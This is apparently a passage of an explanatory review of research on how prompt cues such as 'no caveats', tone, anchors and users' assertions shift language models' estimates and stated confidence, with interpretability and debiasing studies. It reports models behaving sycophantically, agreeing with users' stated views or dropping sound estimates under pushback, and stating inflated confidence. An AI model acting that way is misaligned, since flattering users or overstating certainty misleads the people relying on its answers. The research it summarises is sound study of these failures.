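Both prompts also pushed forecasts further from 50%, which reduces accuracy when the extra confidence is unjustified. That can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts almost as far from 50% as Propose-Evaluate-Select did, and accuracy, if anything, improved. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without reasoning that way, and that generating and judging several answers at once disrupted their reasoning.

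The tip is the closest of these prompts to a demand for a straight answer. It was $100 for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, falling to nothing for a forecast of 50%. Forecasts moved an average of about 2.6 percentage points further from 50%, but accuracy did not reliably change. The warning against overconfidence, which is closer to an invitation to add caveats, had almost no effect. The study used only 100 questions, so it could easily have missed changes in accuracy smaller than about 0.01 in Brier score.

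A simpler analysis, which treated all forecasts as independent, found small gains from three prompts, including two that asked how often similar events happen. The researchers then built longer prompts from the promising ones and added others from earlier research and automatic prompt-writing tools. They tested these on the same questions and included two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt was reliably better than the neutral one. One prompt, written by expert human forecasters, asked for a chain of conditional odds and was significantly worse than the neutral prompt in the main analysis.

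Nobody appears to have repeated the 38 prompts on newer models. The closest test is *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026). Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they took place. One prompt asked for the most likely score and then the probabilities of a win, draw or loss. The other asked for the probabilities first. The order had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the probabilities, with Brier scores differing by 0.0008 on the 0-to-2 version of the scale.

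But the order did affect which scores the models named. When they gave probabilities first, they predicted a draw about four percentage points more often, although the average probability they gave to a draw fell by 0.2 points. The prompt seems to have changed how the models turned their probabilities into a single answer, rather than the probabilities themselves.

### Why a stable score can hide unstable answers

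A cue can change many answers without changing the average score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a neutral prompt and again with "no caveats" (the figures are invented):

| | Right with "no caveats" | Wrong with "no caveats" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with neutral prompt** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong with neutral prompt** | 10 | 10 |

The model scores 80% with and without the cue, but 10 of its 100 answers change from right to wrong and another 10 change from wrong to right. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the cue had no effect.

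A framing cue can change a model's forecasts without changing their Brier score. Suppose a model gives each of ten renovations a 60% chance of finishing late, and seven of them do. Its Brier score is 0.22. If adding "no caveats" to the prompt raises every forecast to 80%, the score stays the same, because 60% and 80% are equally far from the observed rate of 70%. A homeowner deciding whether to rent a flat for an extra month might well act differently on the two forecasts.

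*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on very hard science questions, asking each one 100 times beginning with "Please answer" and 100 times beginning with "I order you to answer". The polite version raised accuracy by as much as 60 percentage points on some questions and lowered it by as much on others, and the differences balanced out over the whole set. Chance can't explain a 60-point gap, because with 100 runs per prompt the standard error of the difference on any one question is at most about seven points. But the study didn't include neutral paraphrases, so the cause may be the particular words rather than their politeness.

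In the July study of tone, Flash Lite got 25 questions wrong with the rude prompt that it had got right with the neutral one. The net loss was only 17 questions, so it must have got about eight right with the rude prompt that it had got wrong with the neutral one. Similarly, in the forecasting study, adding "This is very important to my career" left the average Brier score unchanged in the simpler analysis, but the change for individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.09. Some of that spread may be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers didn't measure.

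Paraphrasing a question can change which answers a model gets right with little change in its overall accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing usually changed a model's accuracy by no more than five points, yet the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across paraphrases on up to 23% of questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose by half a point, but its grade changed on 16.5% of the questions. On the factual questions, a grade could be right, wrong or not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. A study of requests to drop caveats should therefore count changed answers in each direction and compare the total with the number that change under paraphrasing alone.

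Worst-case scores also need careful interpretation. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded each problem about 20 times on average, including polite versions and versions set in an artist's studio or a kitchen. One small model, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems as originally worded, 38.2% in every wording, and 99.2% in at least one. Occasional failures can produce an every-wording score this low, since a model with an independent 5% chance of failing each of 20 wordings would get all of them right only 36% of the time. Some rewordings may also have lost information. Phi-4 solved the polite version of one problem but failed a version that turned the problem's facts into a list of questions, replying that there was not enough information to answer.

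## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether a request for "no caveats" changes its estimate or only the number it reports. If they have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, they can look for the estimate in its internal activity before the model puts it into words. So far they have mainly studied anchors and stated confidence, in fairly small open models.

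### How researchers look inside

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that transforms each token's information separately.

A probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. A similar probe could be trained on neutral prompts to predict the model's estimate of how many weeks a renovation will take. If adding "no caveats" then lowered the model's answer to six weeks while the probe's prediction stayed at eight, the cue would seem to have changed only the stated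 answer, not the underlying estimate. But a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses its internal information about the cue. The researcher runs two prompts that differ only in the cue, then reruns one with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. If activations from the neutral prompt, inserted at one point in the model, move the cued answer from six weeks towards the neutral answer of eight, that point helps carry the cue's effect.

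A model can have hundreds of thousands of connections between its parts, so patching each one separately takes too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch by multiplying the difference in activation between the two prompts by how strongly the output responds to a small change at that connection. Researchers rank the connections by this score and check whether the highest-ranked ones, known as a circuit, account for most of the effect. They can also steer a model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, for example one associated with high confidence.

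### Is there an internal estimate to report?

A cue can change a model's report without changing the internal state behind it only if such a state exists. For confidence, there is good evidence that one does. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own short answers to trivia questions and asked how confident it was. They focused on the line break right after the answer. A model can't use later tokens when it processes an earlier one, so the request for a rating, which comes later, can't affect how the model processes the line break.

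Steering at the line break after the answer still raised or lowered the model's confidence rating. Swapping in activations from a question on which the model was less confident also lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no such effect. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it has written it, and to retrieve that assessment when asked. The stored assessment also explained differences in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not. Information about confidence probably reaches the rating by other routes too, since restoring the activations at the line break after disrupting the answer brought back only part of the original confidence.

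Presumably, the wording of a question about confidence mostly affects how the model reports an assessment it has already made. An instruction such as "no caveats" usually comes before the answer, so it could also affect the assessment itself.

Forecasts may also form early. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), before a small forecasting model had written any reasoning, probes on the model predicted whether its forecast would be right with an AUROC of about 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5. A test that forced the model to answer early suggested that much of the forecast was already fixed by then. If that is generally true, deleting a caveat from the written reasoning would have little effect on the forecast, but a cue in the prompt could still affect it before the reasoning starts.

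A model's internal assessment of its answer isn't necessarily accurate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) probed Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions. The probes explained 39% of the variance in the model's stated confidence, but similar readings poorly predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.59).

### The path of an anchor

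*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traces how an irrelevant number affects a model's choice of answer. The researchers used 100 estimation questions, each with nine numerical options. A sentence about a slot machine introduced a low or high number (the anchor), and the control prompt had a string of Xs of the same token length in its place. They measured the margin between the model's scores for the correct option and the option that matched the anchor. Anchors reduced this margin in all four models: a Qwen and a Llama model, each with and without post-training.

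The researchers ranked the connections by attribution patching. They then kept the highest-ranked ones at their values from the control prompt and replaced everything else with values from the anchored prompt. They calculated how much of the anchor's effect this removed:

recovery = (margin with circuit kept − margin with everything replaced) / (control margin − margin with everything replaced)

A recovery of 1 means that keeping the circuit at its control values removes the whole effect. The best method for ranking connections gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 0.97 across circuits of all sizes. The equivalent method for ranking whole attention heads and MLP blocks gave 0.60 to 0.71. The anchor's effect therefore seems to depend more on particular paths between components than on a few "biased" components.

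The most important connections started in the middle and late layers in Qwen models, but earlier in Llama models, where they became much less important after the midpoint. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* had found anchoring effects in fairly shallow layers, which fits Llama better than Qwen.

Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Versions of a model with and without post-training shared nearly as many connections, but their circuits were less interchangeable. In the Qwen model without post-training, the model's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect of low anchors, while the top 5% from its post-trained version recovered only 29%. A circuit found in one version can therefore work poorly in another, even if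 most of the connections match.

The study measured the model's preferences at the moment it chose an option, so it can't show whether the anchor changed an underlying estimate or only the choice. A model that writes a number freely might behave differently.

### Components that inflate stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, for the parts that make them state high confidence in wrong answers. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and traced what changed inside the model. They used only cases where the replacement sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings over low ones.

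The components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers, mainly MLP blocks in Qwen and a mix of MLP blocks and attention heads in Llama. Removing the top 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

The researchers repeated the search in Qwen with three other wordings of the confidence question. The table shows how many of the original top ten components recurred and how much replacing the answer changed the preference for high ratings, in the model's raw score units.

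| Confidence question | Top-ten components shared with the original | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 10 | −7.1 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 8 | −10.6 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 7 | −3.8 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 6 | −3.4 |

The model has more than 600 attention heads and MLP blocks, so even six matches are far more than chance would produce. But the size of the change varied threefold, so the wording seems to affect how strongly these components act. This check covered one model and one set of questions, and it varied only the confidence question, not the style of the answer.

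In another check, the researchers replaced the model's answer with four kinds of substitute. In one example, the model had wrongly given a man's occupation as "architect", and the substitutes were "politician" (the correct answer), "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Across many questions, all four kinds reduced the preference for high ratings by similar amounts. The circuit therefore responds to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is right. This fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

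Only three of the top ten components were also among the top ten for producing the factual answer. A demand for a straight answer might therefore raise stated confidence without changing the answer, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. The circuit is also only part of how the model arrives at its confidence. In other cases, where inserting the correct answer raised the preference for high ratings, the top components were entirely different.

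### Praise, criticism and phrases in the reasoning

In the closest test of tone, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put praise, criticism or an irrelevant sentence, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, before the questions. Their paper, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compares the confidence a model stated with the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. The table shows averages for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight tasks.

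| Added text | Stated confidence (out of 10) | Correlation with answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |

All three additions raised stated confidence a little and made it a worse predictor of the answer's probability. The irrelevant sentence produced more than half of the increase that praise did, so much of the effect may come from adding any text. The researchers conclude that tone inflates stated confidence without grounding it in internal probabilities. That is plausible, but they don't report whether the probabilities themselves changed, so praise may have raised those as well.

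Phrases in a model's written reasoning may also affect its confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option in multiple-choice questions. They first searched for phrases associated with high or low confidence and found that "perhaps" and "stuck" went with lower confidence in one small DeepSeek model. But models may simply write such words when a question is hard. To test for a causal effect, the researchers told models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence.

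The prompt also told the models that they tended to be overconfident, so the researchers ran a separate version with only the ban. Another prompt told the models that they were underconfident and should use "confident and decisive language", including the listed phrases. The table shows the calibration error in each case.

| Model | No instruction | Ban and warning | Ban only | Decisive language |
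|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.323 | 0.312 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.404 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.209 |
| gpt-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.287 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.196 | 0.132 |

The ban alone reduced calibration error in six of the seven models, but usually by less than the ban and warning together. Ozaki and colleagues write that asking for decisive language made models more overconfident, yet calibration error fell in five of them. A lower calibration error isn't always an improvement, because Phi-4 mini's accuracy also fell, from 66% to 25%. These results are too mixed to predict what a request for bluntness would do.

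Banning hedges would be roughly the reverse of the main experiment, since it would remove words such as "perhaps" that were associated with lower confidence. So it might raise the probability of the chosen answer as well as make the text sound surer. But the researchers never banned those words, and they controlled the reasoning, whereas a user who asks for no caveats usually means the final reply. Bans can also reduce accuracy. Banning randomly chosen phrases did so in all seven models, and the main experiment's ban cut the accuracy of a Llama-based DeepSeek model from 62% to 25%.

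### Self-ratings compared with probes

Evaluators often ask a model to rate itself because they can't see inside it. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested how well such ratings match probe readings, though for states such as wellbeing and interest instead of confidence. Eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 conversations and rated themselves from 0 to 9 after every turn. The probes measured the same states before and after the rating question.

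Even where the link was positive and statistically significant, the probe reading before the question explained an average of only 2% of the variance in the ratings, while the reading after the question explained 13.6%. The question shifted the readings by a median of about three standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Steering showed that the ratings depended partly on the probed states. But in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state was a rating linked more strongly to its own probe than to the other three. Larger models did no better on this test.

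Confidence may be different, because Gemma's ratings drew on an assessment it had made before the request. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' study, asking for confidence also didn't significantly change the answer probabilities of post-trained models. Still, a self-rating given after "no caveats" may not describe the model's state when it wrote the answer.

### Testing a request to drop caveats

No published study appears to have used probes or patching to examine the effect of a request to drop caveats. An evaluator could do this with an open model and questions that require an estimate in a fixed format. The neutral prompt would need an extra sentence with as many tokens as "no maybes, no qualifiers", to serve the same purpose as the Xs in the anchoring study.

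The probe would also need checking. If a question about reply length can shift the reading of a wellbeing probe, a style instruction could shift the reading of a probe for the estimated number of weeks without changing the estimate itself. The evaluator could test for this with harmless instructions, such as a request for British spelling, and with real evidence, such as a builder's quote. A good probe's reading should change with the quote but not with the spelling request. Patching would then show whether the activity that the probe reads influences the answer.

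If the answer fell to six weeks while the estimate from a probe that passed these checks stayed at eight, that would be good evidence that the cue changed only the model's stated answer. If both fell, the model might have formed a new estimate or interpreted the question differently, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test, asking for "weeks from demolition until the stove works". Even a clear result might not apply to the largest commercial models, whose weights outside researchers can't inspect.

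## Attempts to make answers less sensitive

Users and developers can try to weaken a cue's effect without knowing how the cue works inside the model. They can warn the model about a bias, let it reason for longer, ask for several estimates, rewrite the question, or average the answers to several wordings. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on anchors, equivalent wordings and users' assertions, but apparently none on a request to drop caveats.

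### Warnings

For *Cognitive Mirrors* (October 2026), Zaynab Shahid of Pakistan's National University of Sciences and Technology asked three open models every question twice, once plainly and once after naming a bias, defining it and warning the model to resist it. Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026) reports that a high anchor produced estimates 1.9 times as large as a low anchor did under the plain prompt, and 1.6 times after the warning. Gain wording raised the share of yes answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and by 54 with it.

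The drop from 1.9 to 1.6 would remove about a quarter of the anchor's effect on a logarithmic scale. This drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), but with only ten scenarios per bias, the test could also have been too small to detect a useful reduction. The gain-wording result shows no sign of improvement.

Naming an effect can even bring it out. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B showed conformity, the tendency to go along with a group, only when the prompt named it. But when the model estimated invented quantities, its answers nearly matched the anchor whether or not the prompt named anchoring, with an anchoring index of 0.90 to 1.01. According to the study, using the anchor may be rational here because the prompt contains no other information about the quantity.

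Other instructions have worked somewhat better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) told models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory, a standard account of rational choice. The models' answers to classic psychology questions became modestly more rational, but adding further useful information to the instruction didn't reduce the biases. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The instruction also specified which standard to apply, so on questions about preferences it may have changed the task as well as reduced a bias.

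*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested an instruction to ignore a known outcome. Models were told how a situation had turned out and then asked to reconstruct the probability they would have given beforehand. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave probabilities 3.9 points lower than without it. These were also lower than the forecasts it made without knowing the outcome, so the instruction may have made it overcorrect.

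Overcorrection also appeared in a test of sycophancy. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models debate questions such as "Do video games make kids smarter?" and added an assertion such as "It is certainly the case" or its opposite. They told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This instruction helped some models, but it made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more and some Claude models disagree more. The instruction helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when the assertions had the strongest effect.

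A user can also question an answer after the model gives it. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes its title as a follow-up question and gives examples in which a model, when asked, identifies biases in its own answer. These examples can't show how often the revised answer is better. A challenge may also make a model abandon a sound estimate, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did when users questioned its price for a T-shirt and suggested a different one.

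### More reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers may be able to identify an anchor as irrelevant. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested this on 30 management scenarios covering six biases. It limited reasoning models to 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and, where possible, also tested them with reasoning switched off.

The limits had little effect on how much some models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit, and DeepSeek-R1 went over the lowest limit in 79% of its replies. The study therefore compared bias with the number of tokens the models actually used.

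No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. On a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1 (the largest possible shift), answers from reasoning models shifted by 0.031 more than answers from comparable models without reasoning (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). Even the low end of that interval would be an average reduction of only 0.010, compared with typical shifts of around 0.25 to 0.30. But the models rarely used more than about 3,000 tokens, so longer reasoning might still help. In tests by Betley and colleagues, for example, several Claude Opus models were less biased at their maximum reasoning setting than at the high one.

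Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering looked more promising, because it reduced anchoring on all five questions. But the average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the average anchoring shift of 0.163. With only five questions, even that reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

### Several estimates from one prompt

People can sometimes improve an estimate by guessing more than once and averaging. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* adapted this idea for language models. The model had to give five estimates instead of one, each with a weight for how likely it rated that estimate to be. The weights had to add up to 1.

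One question described Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. To get the weighted average, the study multiplied each estimate by its weight and added the results:

(0.15 × 0.5) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.15 × 3) + (0.10 × 5) = 1.925%

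When the prompt asked for a single number, the same model answered 2%, so the longer procedure made almost no difference in this case. Across six model configurations and several biases, the results were mixed:

| Test | Result with five weighted estimates instead of one number |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant anchor | Index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120B |
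| Reconstructing a forecast after learning the outcome | Average shift went from −4.0 to +0.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning |
| Rating an event that the prompt says has happened | Error rose by about 10 points for gpt-oss-120B and fell by about 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Combining a base rate with a test result | Error rose by 1.0 point for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B |
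| Rating two things together as likelier than one of them alone | No reliable change |
| Favouring an option labelled as the default or current choice | No reliable change |

The format also weakened some models' response to good evidence. Advice from someone who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved the estimates of gpt-oss-120B and Gemini less when the models gave five numbers instead of one. A change that makes a model less responsive to everything would reduce framing effects without improving the answers.

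A follow-up tested four models, including Qwen3-8B again, on problems with exact answers. Some required the model to update a probability. Others gave the results of two groups, either as success rates or as failure rates, and asked for the overall chance of success. The table shows the average error on the first kind and the average gap between answers to the two wordings on the second, both in percentage points.

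| What the prompt asked for | Error in updating | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| A short calculation, then one number | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 4.0 |

The short calculation did best on both measures. This doesn't contradict the finding that extra reasoning left biases in place, because these problems, unlike a question about how long a kitchen will take, contain everything needed to work out the answer.

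Asking for weights made the results worse than asking for estimates alone. Weighted and simple averages of the same estimates differed by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights must have led the models to produce different estimates. The benefit over a single number varied greatly between models. On the problems about two groups, weighted estimates reduced the average error by 5.8 points, but with Gemma 4 excluded, they increased it by 2.8 points.

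The study also used a scale of 0 to 13 instead of the usual 0 to 100, to discourage models from copying numbers out of the prompt. The share of replies that repeated a percentage from the question fell from 31% to about 1%, but the average error rose by almost 7 points.

### Rewriting the question

A developer can remove a cue instead of telling the model to resist it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into assertions of varying certainty. AI judges scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored higher by about 24% of the scale.

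The researchers then compared ways of handling the assertions. The table gives estimates from their statistical model. Lower values mean less sycophancy, and only the differences between values are meaningful.

| How the model handled the assertion | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Replied to it directly | 1.13 |
| Replied with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
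| Answered a question that another model had written from it | −0.55 |

The last method worked best, probably because it kept the assertion out of the answering model's prompt. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" leaves the assertion in the prompt, and in a separate comparison it helped less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

The scores may exaggerate the benefit. The judges scored replies for excessive agreement, flattery and attempts to please, and a reply to a plain question has no stated opinion to agree with, so the score could fall even if the model's verdict on pasta stayed the same. The scoring may also explain why the instruction not to be sycophantic worked here but was unreliable in the test by Bhalla and Gligorić, where models could answer only yes or no. Such an instruction can remove flattery from a 150-word reply without changing its conclusion.

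The UK AI Security Institute advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". By the same logic, a user would replace "surely it can't take more than a month?" with "how long will it take?"

Other methods leave the wording in place but make the model consider the opposite version. Bhalla and Gligorić had models go through five steps, including what the answer would be if the user had asserted the reverse and what it would be if the user had asserted nothing. They measured the effect of the assertions as follows:

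score = log₁₀(share of yes answers after "it is true" / share of yes answers after "it is not true")

A score of 0 means the assertions made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model said yes ten times as often when the user did. With the five steps, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the most certain assertions fell from 1.40 (about 25 times as often) to 0.02 (almost no difference). Most models ended up near 0, though Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37 and Claude Haiku 4.5 became more contrarian. In a further check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers when the prompt included real evidence.

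The five steps came with ten worked examples and let the models write out their reasoning, while the plain prompts allowed only a one-word answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the examples or the extra reasoning rather than from considering the opposite. A control prompt with the same amount of reasoning but no opposite assertion would separate these causes.

Lim and colleagues used a similar idea in DeFrame, a method for reducing social bias. One of their examples pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men". The model first answers the original question, then considers the opposite wording, draws up guidelines for a fair answer and revises its reply. On BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, DeFrame reduced the gap between positive and negative wordings by 92% and the overall bias score by 93%, averaged over eight small models. Other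 debiasing prompts often lowered the overall bias but left the gap between wordings in place, and some widened it.

These figures are weak evidence about numerical estimates. The BBQ questions in this test left out the information needed to choose between two groups, so "unknown" was always correct. A model that learned from the guidelines to answer "unknown" every time would show no bias and no gap, but that answer would be useless to someone asking how long a kitchen will take.

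### Averaging over wordings

A user can also ask the same question in several wordings, each in a new conversation, and average the answers. This reduces the noise from wording but not the effect of a cue that appears in every prompt. Suppose a model's neutral answers average 20% for the chance that a renovation finishes more than a month late, and "no caveats" adds 7 points (the figures are invented). Five wordings that all include the cue might give these results:

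| Wording | Effect of wording (points) | Effect of cue (points) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | +7 | 30% |
| Second | −2 | +7 | 25% |
| Third | +1 | +7 | 28% |
| Fourth | −4 | +7 | 23% |
| Fifth | +2 | +7 | 29% |
| **Average** | **0** | **+7** | **27%** |

In this simplified example, the effects of wording cancel exactly. In practice, averaging reduces them by a factor of the square root of the number of wordings. If the standard deviation between wordings is 2.5 points, the average of 25 wordings has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. But the typical distance from the neutral average of 20% falls only from 7.4 points to 7.0, because the 7 points from the cue remain. The averaged answers would agree closely and look more trustworthy than they are.

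Averaging answers across prompts can cancel a cue if half the prompts contain its opposite, as with gain and loss wordings or high and low anchors. The cue cancels fully only when the two versions shift the answer by equal amounts in opposite directions. "No caveats" has no obvious opposite that would do this. If "feel free to add caveats" lowered the answer from 20% to 18%, averaging that with the 27% from "no caveats" would give 22.5%, still above the neutral answer. Leaving the cue out would be easier and more accurate.

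Five estimates from a single prompt are a poor substitute for estimates from five separate prompts, because they share their wording as well as the cue, and each estimate can influence the next. Averaging five estimates reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

### Asking for a short answer

Someone who wants a short answer can ask for a range along with the estimate. A homeowner could write: "Give your best estimate of the weeks from demolition until the stove works, and a range with an 80% chance of containing the true figure. One line only." The answer might be "8 weeks (6 to 12)", which is hardly longer than "8" and still shows the uncertainty. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this request keeps the estimate closer to the neutral answer than asking for "just a number" does.

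Some indirect evidence supports spelling out the question. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and found that more detailed prompts reduced most of the biases by up to 14.9%, though they made one worse by up to 8.8%. Asking for several estimates looks less promising, since it sometimes made models less accurate. The order of the numbers may not matter much. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* had models give a single best number before their five estimates and found no reliable change in average error or in the gap between wordings. Any range a model gives could also be too narrow, because models are often overconfident.

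Another option is to ask the question with no style request, then use a second message to ask the model to shorten its answer to the estimate, the range and the most important caveat. The model then produces its estimate before it sees the request for brevity, although it could still change the figure when it rewrites the answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that answers kept much more of their length when models wrote freely first and applied a restriction afterwards, but they restricted punctuation and common words, not caveats.

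An evaluator could compare a neutral prompt, "just a number", the one-line request for a range, and the two-message method on questions with known answers. This would show which short format keeps estimates closest to those from the neutral prompt, and whether the 80% ranges contain the true figure about 80% of the time.
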